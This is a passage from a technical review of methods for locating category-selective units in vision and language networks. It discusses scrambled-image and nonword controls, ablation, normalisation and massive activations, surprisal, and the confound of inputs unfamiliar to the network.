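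Models that read characters or bytes avoid the mismatch. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, character tokenization always gave a word and its derived nonword the same number of tokens. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) includes ByT5, which reads bytes, in its tests of rhyme. It also makes ordinary models read single letters by inserting slashes, so that "boy" becomes b/o/y. Slashes are easy to add, but they double the length of the text and make every word look strange. A byte-level model needs no slashes, but it is a different network, so its results can't show which units in Llama or Gemma were selected because of splitting.

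## What image contrasts have found in vision networks

Scrambling an image doesn't change its number of pixels, so image controls avoid the length mismatch that tokenization causes for nonwords. The harder problem with images is choosing which stimuli to compare.

### Two kinds of image localizer

An object localizer compares intact pictures with scrambled ones to find units or brain areas that respond to objects in general. A category localizer compares one kind of picture with others, such as faces with scenes and cars. Researchers often put these pictures on phase-scrambled backgrounds so that a small face and a large car both fill the frame with contrast. The scrambling is then part of every picture rather than a separate condition.

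The table uses three invented units to show what each localizer can detect. The object contrast is the average response to the two intact conditions minus the average response to the two scrambled ones. The last column is the interaction described earlier, which subtracts any preference for faces that remains after scrambling.

| Unit responds to | Faces | Other objects | Scrambled faces | Scrambled objects | Object contrast | Faces − objects | Interaction |
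|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Any object | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The spectrum typical of face photographs | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A category localizer without scrambled images does not distinguish the first unit from the third, although the third would respond just as well to a cloudy haze. It also gives no baseline, so a unit that responds at 5 to faces, 2 to objects and 8 to noise would count as face-selective.

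Three recent studies of category preferences in networks all rely on category localizers, and only one of them uses scrambled images to select units.

### Selecting and silencing category units

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, asked whether units that prefer faces, bodies, scenes or written words appear in a network that is never taught those categories. They used an AlexNet trained by self-supervision, without labels, on ImageNet photographs. The network receives differently cropped or coloured versions of each photograph and learns to represent them alike, while keeping the dimensions of its representation as independent as possible.

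Their localizer has 288 greyscale pictures in each of five categories (faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters) and 144 scrambled images. To count as a face unit, a unit had to respond more to faces than to each of the other five conditions, after correction for the false discovery rate. This excludes units that respond to scrambled images as strongly as to faces. It might not exclude the third unit in the table, whose average response to scrambled images would be only 6.5 if half of them were made from faces. Excluding that unit would require a separate scrambled condition for each category.

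Prince and colleagues found selective units in every layer, and deeper layers tended to have more of them, with stronger selectivity. The selectivity also held on 400 colour pictures with a much wider range of objects than the first set, in which the objects were all cars and guitars.

To test what the units do, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's output to name the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 61.5% of images. They then set all the units selective for one category to zero, across the layers.

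| Units silenced | ImageNet categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face | Dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body | Animals, clothing |
| Scene | Places, large objects |
| Word | Insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

ImageNet has no category for faces, but many pictures of seat belts and cradles include people. For each lesion, the researchers used half of the test images to find the ten categories that lost the most accuracy and the other half to measure the change. Silencing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten categories selected for that lesion by 53.2 percentage points, while silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points.

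As a control, they silenced the same number of random units in each layer, and the damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories. The original effect therefore can't be explained by which layers the units were in. The control didn't match the size of the activations, but large activations alone would not explain why silencing different sets of units harms different categories. This is much clearer evidence of separate functions than the social and mathematical localizers have produced in language models.

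The damage to dog-breed recognition suggests that the label "face-selective" may be too narrow. These units may respond to rounded heads, or to fur and skin around a pair of dark spots, and human faces may be the closest match among the localizer's pictures.

A preference for a category is also much weaker than the ability to detect it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on about 5,200 units of a conventionally trained AlexNet. One common measure divides the difference between two mean responses by their sum:

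selectivity = (mean for the category − mean for everything else) / (mean for the category + mean for everything else)

Gale and colleagues found that the most selective units in AlexNet missed many pictures of their preferred category, responded to many others, or both. Suppose a unit's response is 10 for one in ten dalmatians and one in a hundred other pictures, and 0 for the rest. Its mean responses are 1 and 0.1, so its selectivity, the difference between the means divided by their sum, is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82 out of a possible 1. The unit still misses 90% of dalmatians, and in a million pictures with 1,000 dalmatians, it would respond to 100 of them and to 9,990 other things. Reporting hits and false alarms alongside a t value or d′ would show both kinds of error.

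### Predicting brain responses

Prince and colleagues also used the selected units to predict brain activity in eight people who had looked at photographs in a scanner. The prediction for a face area could use only face units and positive weights, most of which had to be zero or close to it. On 515 photographs not used for fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.58 for the main face area, 0.69 for the main scene area, 0.48 for a body area and 0.28 for a word area.

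The restriction on weights was essential. With ordinary regression, which allows negative weights, every group of units predicted every kind of area reasonably well. For example, if a face area responds at 10 to faces and 3 to scenes, and a scene unit responds at 3 to faces and 10 to scenes, then 13 minus the scene unit's response predicts the face area's response perfectly. Successful prediction by ordinary regression is therefore weak evidence that a network's face units resemble the brain's face areas.

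A network trained only to tell people's faces apart did worse than the face units, with a correlation of 0.32 for the same face area. The test photographs show all kinds of everyday scenes, so predicting the area's responses mostly requires recognizing which photographs contain faces or similar things. The researchers acknowledge that the test provides little evidence about whether the selected units also capture how the area responds to different faces.

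### Testing the same units on several image sets

Janini and Cichy searched eight self-supervised networks, all with the ResNet-50 design, which is much deeper than AlexNet. They selected units using 150 images each of faces, scenes and objects, and no scrambled images. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to objects and more to faces than to scenes, each at p < 0.001. This excludes units that respond more to faces than to objects but most to scenes. Fewer than one unit in a thousand would pass by chance.

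They then tested the units on two other sets with different low-level properties:

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | Black and white |
| Background | White, for faces and objects | Phase-scrambled |
| Pictures per category | 80 | 144 |
| Categories | Faces, scenes, objects, bodies, words | Adult and child faces, houses, hallways, cars, instruments, limbs, numbers, letters, scrambled images |

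Prince and colleagues used these sets, the second as their localizer and the first as their test. Each study's results are a check on the other's, since units selected with either the black-and-white pictures or a third set of photographs keep their preferences on the colour images.

In the final layer of all eight networks, the selected face units responded more to faces than to objects, bodies, scenes and symbols in both test sets. The scene units responded more to scenes, houses and hallways than to the other categories. On average, 3.6% of the units in this layer were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective.

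Units in earlier layers also passed the initial selection, but their preferences did not hold across the test sets. They had probably responded to a simpler property that distinguished the faces used for selection from the objects and scenes, such as the plain grey background behind the faces. But because the test averaged the responses of all the selected units, a few early units could still have a stable preference, and some units in the final layer could lack one.

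### What the face and scene units respond to

The same study compared the selected units with two brain areas in 32 people: the fusiform face area, which prefers faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which prefers scenes. Janini and Cichy located the brain areas with the same pictures they had used to select units, then measured responses to 5,152 pictures in 40 conditions. Several conditions work like steps in a control hierarchy, although the researchers chose them to reproduce known findings about the brain.

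One step uses texforms, unrecognisable images that keep an object's texture and coarse form. At least nine people tried to name each texform, and the researchers kept only those for which at least 75% of the answers named different things. The networks' face units responded more to texforms of animals than to texforms of objects, and the scene units responded most to texforms of large objects. The corresponding brain areas had the same preferences. Texture and coarse form therefore account for part of these units' preference for animals or large objects.

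The statistics allow for much variation between networks. The researchers tested each network separately, then asked whether more networks showed an effect than chance would predict. For animal texforms against small-object texforms in the face units, this gave p = 0.0004. With eight networks and a 5% threshold, that value corresponds to a significant effect in only three or four networks. The networks were trained on the same photographs and tested on the same pictures, so they are not fully independent.

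Line drawings are almost the reverse of texforms, because they keep the arrangement of a face but remove its texture. The fusiform face area responded more to cartoon faces than to photographs of objects. Only one network's face units did the same, and those in four networks responded more to the objects. The networks' face units did respond more to animal faces, and to objects that look like faces, than to similar objects without the resemblance. So they are somewhat sensitive to the shape of a face, but seem to need realistic texture as well. Drawings and photographs aren't entirely comparable, though, since a thin drawing on a grey background has much less texture and contrast for the networks to respond to. Drawings of objects would have been a better control.

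For scenes, the researchers rearranged the walls, floors and other surfaces in photographs of empty rooms into a meaningless configuration. This is similar to block scrambling, but the pieces follow the structure of the room. Both the place area and the networks' scene units responded more to the intact rooms. But the units were also sensitive to objects. The place area preferred an empty room to four pieces of furniture on a plain background, whereas only three of the networks did and four preferred the furniture. Janini and Cichy suggest that the training photographs may be the reason, because only 0.2% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures showed an empty room.

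Across all 40 conditions, the average response of the face units correlated with that of the fusiform face area at 0.73, and the average response of the scene units correlated with that of the place area at 0.93. Part of this is because the units and the brain areas both respond strongly to the preferred category. Without that category, the correlations fall to 0.59 and 0.83. These are still high, and are better evidence of similarity because the localizer did not select units for their responses to chairs, textures or animals.

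### Face units in untrained networks

Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that face-selective units can appear in networks with random weights, before any training. If so, a preference for faces might come from a network's design and owe nothing to experience. Both of the self-supervised studies looked for such units, found candidates, and then found that their preferences did not carry over to other pictures. In the sixth layer of AlexNet, Prince and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions:

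| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words | 35.7% | 14.6% |
| Average t value of selective units | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Preferences held on new image set | Yes | No |

The untrained units respond differently to the faces in that set, and chance can't explain the difference, since the researchers corrected for the number of units. With 288 pictures in each condition, a t of 6.6 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55.

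The likely reason is that random filters still respond to patterns of light and dark. Photographs of faces tend to resemble each other more than photographs of assorted objects, because they share an oval in the middle and dark patches where the eyes are. A random filter that happens to match this layout will respond consistently more to faces, but this preference disappears when researchers change the background or the size or position of the faces.

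Reports on face-selective units in untrained networks could disagree because they used different tests. If researchers select units with half of an image set and test them on the other half, an untrained network can pass because both halves have the same layout. It may fail if the units must also prefer faces in a set with different low-level properties. Both results would be correct, but only the stricter test is relevant to whether the units prefer faces in general.

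Phase-scrambled faces would only partly test whether an untrained unit recognises faces. Scrambling preserves the spectrum of face photographs, so it would expose a unit that responds to that spectrum. But it also destroys the layout of light and dark, so a unit that responds to a bright oval with two dark patches would lose its preference and appear to recognise faces. New photographs, with faces in different places and at different sizes, are a better test of whether a unit is responding to that layout.

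Some untrained units may still have a stable preference for faces, despite the failures to generalise. Random weights differ with each draw, and Janini and Cichy tested the average of their candidates. Researchers could test this directly by using Baek and colleagues' pictures to select untrained units, testing those units on both of the other image sets, and repeating this with many sets of random weights.

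### Category contrasts in a multimodal model

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) applied a brain localizer to a larger and more recent kind of network. The model, Topo-Omni, is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts text, images, video and sound. As with TopoLM, extra training encourages nearby units on a sheet to respond similarly, but here one sheet covers the whole model.

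The localizer consists of short films, divided into five runs. The researchers selected units using either the odd or the even runs and measured their responses in the other runs, so the selection did not bias the measurements. They also compared the units' average responses to ten conditions with those of the corresponding human brain areas.

| Contrast | d′ | Correlation with the human area |
|---|---|---|
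| Faces − objects | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Scenes − objects | 0.21 | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Bodies − objects | 0.21 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Words − objects | 0.19 | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Objects − words | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The preferences are weak. At a d′ of 0.36, a cut-off halfway between the two means would sort about 57% of stimuli correctly, and at 0.14 only 53%. The paper reports large t values, such as 27.4 for faces, but these greatly overstate the certainty because they are calculated as if 339 units were independent observations.

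The object contrast comes closest to an object localizer, because the words appeared on scrambled backgrounds. But it doesn't compare intact objects with scrambled ones, so a unit could prefer the objects because it responds weakly to letters.

To test whether the model uses these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated how much each unit's average activation differed between faces and everything else, then added or subtracted that difference. Subtracting it from the top 10% of face units reduced the model's accuracy at identifying faces to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Doing the same to the other categories' units hardly affected accuracy on faces. Adding the difference to 15% of the face units made the model detect a face in nearly every stimulus. Adding the equivalent difference for bodies, scenes or objects had a much weaker effect.

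Subtraction of this kind differs from ablation, which sets a unit's response to zero. Suppose a unit averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else. Ablation removes its response to every picture. Subtracting the difference of 2 lowers its usual response to a face to 1, which is its usual response to anything else, and lowers a response of 1 to −1. The subtraction therefore removes exactly the signal that marks a face, or reverses it if the researchers subtract more. The results are good evidence that later parts of the model use this signal, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the units are necessary, because a model without them might still recognise faces from what remains.

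The audio part of the same experiment does use a degraded control, comparing spoken nonwords with quilted speech, which is made by cutting a recording into short pieces and joining them in a new order. Quilting keeps low-level properties of the sound but destroys the structure of speech, and since neither condition has any meaning, the contrast is fairly specific to that structure. The selected units responded less to quilted speech than to all the other conditions (d′ = −0.19), and their responses across conditions correlated at 0.69 with those of the human speech area. The model's vision units showed no such preference, even though films were playing at the same time.

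The researchers also used the model to look for unknown brain areas. They grouped segments of 49 films by content, then used scans of 83 people to compare brain responses to each group with responses to the rest. They report new networks for animals and for natural landscapes, mostly in the right prefrontal cortex. All 105 landscape segments came from one film, labelled "mountainbike", and the 135 animal segments from another, "planetearth". Each comparison is therefore nearly one film against all the others, so the difference could come from camera movement, music or how exciting the film was. Landscapes from many films would be a much better test, and scrambled versions of the same segments would show how much of the response depends on recognising what is in them.

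### How far the contrasts reach

The contrasts support claims at different levels of processing:

| Contrast | Result in networks | Level it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One category against others | Preferences hold across image sets in late layers | Features that distinguish categories, which may or may not amount to recognition |
| Animal texforms against object texforms | Preferences survive in face and scene units | Texture and coarse form |
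| Intact rooms against rearranged surfaces | Scene units prefer intact rooms | Arrangement of large parts |
| Spoken nonwords against quilted speech | Audio units prefer nonwords | Structure of speech sounds |

None of these studies selected units by comparing intact images with only phase-scrambled ones, or with block-scrambled, texture-synthesised or smoothly warped ones. Prince and colleagues came closest, but they used scrambled images as one of five controls. The experiments on textures and warps described earlier measured how whole layers or networks respond, so they don't show whether a particular set of units depends on shape or arrangement.

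Localizers that use phase-scrambled controls would probably select different units from those that use texture-synthesised controls. Phase scrambling removes edges, so comparing intact images with phase-scrambled ones could select units even in early layers. Comparing intact images with synthesised textures should favour later units that depend on how features are arranged, provided that a different network made the textures. If silencing these texture-contrast units harmed object recognition more than silencing the same number of phase-contrast units, with layer and activation size matched, the network would depend on arrangement in a way that category localizers can't reveal.

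Some of this work can use existing pictures. Janini and Cichy have intact and texform versions of the same 145 animals, 145 large objects and 145 small objects, but their published comparisons are between animals and objects within each version. Subtracting the response to each texform from the response to its original would show how much more strongly their face and scene units respond when the picture is recognisable.

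## When degraded inputs are simply unfamiliar to the network

Language models are trained on many sentences but hardly any nonword lists, and image classifiers on many photographs but probably no phase-scrambled ones. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A unit that only separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs will respond differently to intact and degraded ones, even if it has nothing to do with grammar or objects.

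Graded controls don't separate structure from familiarity, because each step away from a sentence usually reduces both. Word lists keep familiar words, jabberwocky keeps familiar grammatical frames, and nonword lists keep neither. A unit that measured only familiarity could show the same order of response strengths across these conditions as the human language areas.

Unfamiliar input can change a unit's activation in several ways, and each needs its own check.

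### Rescaling by normalisation layers

Transformers rescale each token's list of numbers before passing it to the next component. In the common version, called LayerNorm, the rescaled value of unit i is

(xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

where the mean and variance are taken over the whole list and ε is a tiny constant. The network then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. Every unit's rescaled value therefore depends on all the others.

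Suppose four units have activations of [2, 1, −1, −2] for a sentence and [2, 5, −5, −2] for a nonword list. The first unit's activation is 2 in both, but rescaling changes it to 1.26 for the sentence and 0.53 for the nonword list. If the unit's activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each condition, and the scale is constant within a condition, the t-value for the difference between conditions is 0 before rescaling and about 33 afterwards, with 240 stimuli per condition. A localizer that reads the outputs of whole blocks would not detect this difference at the first unit, but could detect it in the next block's outputs, because that block uses the rescaled values.

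Researchers can detect this by comparing the variance of the lists in the two conditions. They can also rerun the nonwords with the denominator fixed at a value typical of sentences and see whether the preference shrinks. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a similar technique for another purpose in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replaced the activation of one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, first with the denominator free to change and then with it fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons. For six "entropy neurons", fixing the denominator removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all.

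Entropy neurons change how confident the model is but rarely which token it ranks first. A model is probably less certain after a nonword list than after a sentence, so a localizer could wrongly select units that regulate confidence as language units. Measuring both loss and accuracy can help detect this error, because silencing such units should change the loss much more than the accuracy.

### Units with extreme activations

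*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations in many transformers are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a layer were this large. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These large activations always appeared in the same two units, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

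In other models, including Mistral-7B, they also appear at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The localizer sentence from AlKhamissi and colleagues about directors and diplomacy contains "of", but their nonword list has no real function words. A unit could therefore respond to sentences only because they contain one of these triggers.

The size of the activation has surprisingly little effect on t. Suppose a unit averages v over the tokens of any sentence that contains a trigger, and 0 for all other sentences and for every nonword list. If a share p of the n sentences contains a trigger, then

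t = √(n × p / (1 − p))

and v cancels out. With 240 sentences, t is 15.5 if half of them have a trigger and 5.2 if a tenth do, whether v is 1 or 1,000. Extreme units do dominate averages, though. If 99 selected units prefer sentences by 0.1 and one prefers them by 77, that single unit accounts for 89% of the average preference. Dividing each unit's responses by their standard deviation before averaging prevents this.

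Reading only the last token avoids most triggers, but a trigger in the middle of a sentence can still affect that token. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them.

Small differences in the input can also have large effects. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one channel in the input to a particular feed-forward layer controls whether a token develops a massive activation. The channel is the same for every input to a given model, and massive activations appear when its value passes a threshold. Researchers could compare this channel's values for sentences and controls. In some models, including Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations instead build up over many layers (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025).

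Units with extreme activations are the most likely to mislead in ablation experiments. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting these activations to their usual values instead gave 68.94%, and zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not lower accuracy. Replacing activations with their means is therefore the obvious check, especially for the 46 language units in Gemma-2B.

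The last layer has a different kind of extreme unit, whose activation is large for most inputs rather than at a few tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 of these units in each of eight models. Setting them to zero reduced next-token prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, but hardly affected OPT or Gemma. Zeroing the same number of random units never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the extreme units favour very common tokens, such as "the" and "a".

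Such a unit doesn't get a high t just because its activation is large in both conditions. But Stolfo and colleagues report that when models are uncertain, their predictions move towards overall token frequencies, so the activations of these units may shift after a nonword list. Researchers can check whether a selected unit's activation follows the frequency of the token the model predicts, as Macocco and colleagues did.

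### Surprise

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave the token)

A token with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Nonword lists contain many unlikely tokens. If surprisal averages 5 bits in sentences and 9 in nonword lists, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, a unit whose activation falls linearly with surprisal separates the two conditions with a d′ of 2. With 240 stimuli per condition, the t-statistic is about 22.

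One way to detect a unit that responds to surprise is to compare its activation on more and less surprising sentences. Suppose its activation falls by 0.1 for each extra bit of surprise. If that relationship stays linear well beyond the range of ordinary sentences, a gap of 4 bits between conditions would account for a difference of 0.4. If the observed difference is 1.0, surprise would not explain the other 0.6.

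Researchers should also test for uncertainty about the next token, which is different from unfamiliarity with the input. The last word of a sentence may be entirely expected even when the token after it is hard to predict.

### Systematic errors on distorted images

An image classifier has to choose one of its categories even when an image contains no object, and its choices follow a pattern. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of distortion, using 16 categories. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly, while the networks increasingly favoured a few categories that varied with the distortion. ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle under strong uniform noise, and a dog or a bird under phase noise.

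This could reverse a contrast for some units. Suppose a dog unit's response is 10 to dogs, 2 to other objects and 8 to phase-scrambled images of any category. With equal numbers of images from all 16 categories, its average response to intact images is 2.5, so its t-value is strongly negative and an object localizer would exclude it. The localizer might easily select a bottle unit in the same network.

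Listing the network's answers to the control images or calculating t separately for each category would reveal the problem. Researchers should also record the probability of each answer, because a network can choose "dog" most often without ever assigning it a high probability.

### Grammar units or familiar-text units?

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) used jabberwocky to test the familiarity explanation directly. It compared ordinary grammar, which is hierarchical because words form phrases within larger phrases, with invented "linear" rules based on word position. One linear rule puts "doesn't" after the fourth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter", and another reverses the whole sentence.

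They studied six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and wrote three grammars of each type in English, Italian and Japanese. The model saw ten labelled examples of a grammar, then judged whether a new sentence followed the rule. To find the units that mattered, the researchers paired each sentence with one that had the opposite answer and estimated each unit's effect as

effect ≈ gradient × (activation for the partner − activation for the sentence)

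The gradient is computed from the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", not its loss. The top 1% of units inside the attention and feed-forward components overlapped much more between different hierarchical grammars than between hierarchical and linear grammars (p < 0.001).

The ablations set units to their mean activation, which avoids the worst effects of zeroing extreme units. Every set compared had the same number of units from each layer. In English, ablating the hierarchical units hurt judgements of hierarchical grammars more than ablating the linear units did (p < 0.001). On linear grammars, the effects of ablating the two sets did not differ significantly (p = 0.73).

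Hierarchical sentences are also far more familiar than linear ones, so the "hierarchical" units might only have been units for ordinary text. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the experiments with invented words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". If familiarity explained the results, they expected three things:

- The models would judge hierarchical and linear jabberwocky about equally well.
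- The units for hierarchical English and hierarchical jabberwocky would hardly overlap, and silencing the English ones would leave jabberwocky unaffected.
- The linear units, which would really be units for strange text, would matter more for jabberwocky than the hierarchical ones.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models and three grammars of each type, where guessing would give 50%.

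| Words | Hierarchical | Linear | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.6% | 63.2% | 20.4 |
| Invented | 65.6% | 56.6% | 9.0 |

The advantage for hierarchical grammars shrank but did not disappear, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues consider this result too weak to reject the first prediction. The evidence against the other two predictions is stronger. Units for hierarchical English overlapped substantially with units for hierarchical jabberwocky. Silencing the hierarchical English units reduced accuracy on hierarchical jabberwocky more than silencing the linear English units did (p = 0.004). On linear jabberwocky, the effects of silencing the two sets did not differ significantly (p = 0.41), but accuracy was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall. The researchers conclude that the units respond primarily to structure and depend only slightly on meaning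 or familiar text.

The study rules out that these units work only on familiar words, but it is less convincing on whether they rely on familiar patterns. Although the paper describes replacing every word, its printed jabberwocky examples keep "a", "the", "is" and "by". The incorrect version of every hierarchical English sentence swaps the last two words, so it ends in an article, as in "a woman reads chapter a". The jabberwocky equivalent is "a wug ungos snorfle the". A unit that detects a final article, which is very rare in English, would help with all three hierarchical grammars in both English and jabberwocky. It would not help with reversed sentences, where the correct version ends in an article.

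Such a unit would reproduce much of the overlap pattern without representing hierarchy. Putting the error in a different place in each grammar would test this, for example by using "woman a reads a chapter" in one of them.

### Training on distorted images

Training a network on a distortion can make it familiar, but in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, this rarely helped with other distortions. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time, and each network outperformed people on the distortion it had seen. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed near chance on uniform noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel. A network trained on uniform noise also performed near chance on salt-and-pepper noise, though the two look much alike to people.

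Training on several distortions did not help much either. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise scored 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

These are convolutional networks from 2018, trained on a fairly small set of photographs, so the figures may not hold for larger models with more varied training. The results still show that unfamiliarity need not be a single quantity, since a network familiar with one kind of noise can fail on another. Good performance on block-scrambled images is therefore weak evidence of how a network will respond to phase scrambling.

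### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided the false edges of block scrambling by leaving the picture intact and scrambling the network's features instead. They trained a base network whose units each took input from only a small patch of the image, then froze its weights. This network outputs a grid in which each position holds a list of features. They shuffled the positions and passed the grid to a second network, which could combine features across the whole image.

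Shuffling the features only during testing reduced accuracy sharply for sketches, moderately for ImageNet photographs and only a little for a collection of animal photographs. Within ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed for zebras and brain coral but fell sharply for water towers and horse carts. Networks seem to use the arrangement of features when local texture isn't enough to identify an object.

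The shuffled grid is also unfamiliar to the second network, so the method moves the problem from the pixels to the features. Farahat and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first shuffled features only between neighbouring positions, which did much less harm and suggests that disturbing the grid is not enough to cause the large losses. They also trained new second networks on shuffled features, always using the same shuffle. Adding one of these networks improved accuracy on sketches, but less than adding one trained on unshuffled features, and did not improve accuracy on the two sets of photographs.

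This second check makes the input familiar while leaving the base network unchanged. However, a fixed shuffle destroys no information, because it always moves each feature to the same place. The second network may have failed to use that information because convolutional filters combine neighbouring positions, and the shuffle had separated features that belong together.

### Matching surprise

A more direct remedy is to choose controls that match the target stimuli in surprisal under the model. Nonword lists are hard to match because few natural sentences have such high surprisal. It is easier to pair grammatical sentences that describe something odd with ungrammatical sentences that describe something ordinary, and keep the pairs with similar surprisal.

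*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) suggests that this is feasible, reporting that pragmatically odd sentences raised surprisal more than ungrammatical ones. A unit that responds more strongly to the ungrammatical sentences in such a set can't simply be tracking surprisal. The noun and verb replacements in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* come close to this design, but they match the original words in length and frequency, not surprisal.

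Researchers who match pseudowords to real words on surprisal have to choose between the total for the word and the average per token. A pseudoword whose two tokens have surprisals of 6 and 2 bits matches a one-token word of 8 bits on the total, but one of 4 bits on the average. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* recommends choosing the units deliberately instead of inheriting them from the tokenizer. Surprisal also differs between models, so each model needs its own matched set.

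Matching stimuli for surprise can also remove some of the effect of the grammatical knowledge under study. A model assigns a low probability to "the keys is" partly because it has learned English grammar. A preference that remains after matching is therefore good evidence against the surprise explanation, but a preference that disappears could still have been grammatical.

### Separating familiarity from structure

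Using several controls with different artefacts helps rule out explanations that depend on an artefact only one of them has. For example, tile borders can't explain why a unit responds more strongly to intact pictures than to smoothly warped ones, which have no tile borders. But if all the controls are unfamiliar to the network, a unit that responds to familiarity will favour the intact picture in every comparison, and the agreement between controls will look like stronger evidence than it is.

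It is better to include stimuli for which familiarity and structure make opposite predictions:

| Stimulus | Example | Familiarity unit | Structure unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sentence | She closed the door and went upstairs | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar sentence | The beekeeper ironed a lighthouse for her trombone | 3 | 10 |
| Familiar list | Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday Saturday Sunday | 10 | 3 |
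| Unfamiliar list | trombone a ironed her lighthouse beekeeper for the | 3 | 3 |

The responses are invented, and real stimuli will not separate the two so cleanly. The strange sentence still contains familiar fragments such as "for her", and the days of the week have their own order. But a unit that responds more to the beekeeper sentence than to the days of the week is unlikely to be responding only to familiarity.

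For images, unfamiliar but well-formed inputs could include invented objects, strange viewpoints and drawings. Photographs of gravel would be familiar inputs without an object. Unfamiliarity is also another possible explanation for the weak responses of face units to cartoon faces in Janini and Cichy's networks, which may have been trained on few cartoons.

### Untrained and retrained networks

No stimulus is familiar to a network with random weights. If its units show the same preference as trained ones on new stimuli, the cause is probably a simple difference between the stimuli, such as length or contrast. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for such differences, but not for familiarity, because training creates both familiarity and the capability being studied, and subtracting the untrained network's preference removes neither.

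Retraining the network on degraded inputs can help test whether unfamiliarity explains a preference for sentences. If units still prefer sentences after training on millions of nonword lists, unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. If the preference disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the network may have learned to process nonword lists with the same units. Retraining can also move a capability elsewhere in the network, so the researcher is no longer studying the original network. O'Connor and Andreas accepted this drawback when they trained a new model for each kind of shuffle.

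Freezing most of the network, as Farahat and colleagues did, limits how much training changes it. Researchers can also check that the network still performs as well on intact inputs and that the original contrast still selects mostly the same units. Training still can't make random nonword lists predictable, because the model can learn how pseudowords are spelled but not which one comes next. Some of the difference in surprise will therefore remain.

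### Why unfamiliarity may matter less than it seems

Lists of nonwords are unfamiliar to people too, since hardly anyone reads them outside a laboratory. Yet *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* cites several studies in which comparing sentences with nonwords reliably identified brain areas engaged in language but not other functions. Researchers had to test those areas on other tasks to show this, because the contrast alone could not. The unfamiliar control did not prevent them from finding the right areas.

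The same approach works for networks. For example, language models are usually trained on a lot of code, so familiarity does not easily explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units respond more strongly to sentences than to C++ code. The argument would be stronger if the code were as predictable to the model as the sentences.

Sensitivity to regularity is also arguably part of the capability. Someone who knows English knows that "the keys are" is normal and "the keys is" is not, and a model learns this from text in which the first is much more common. So a unit that distinguishes them could be a familiarity detector and still have something to do with grammar.

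New sentences can show whether a unit has learned more than common strings. A unit that has only learned common strings should fail on "the zeppelins behind the abbot are", where the verb comes right after a singular noun and the combination of words is probably new. A unit that still distinguishes "are" from "is" there has learned a regularity that applies to sentences the model has never seen, which is much of what people mean by knowing grammar.
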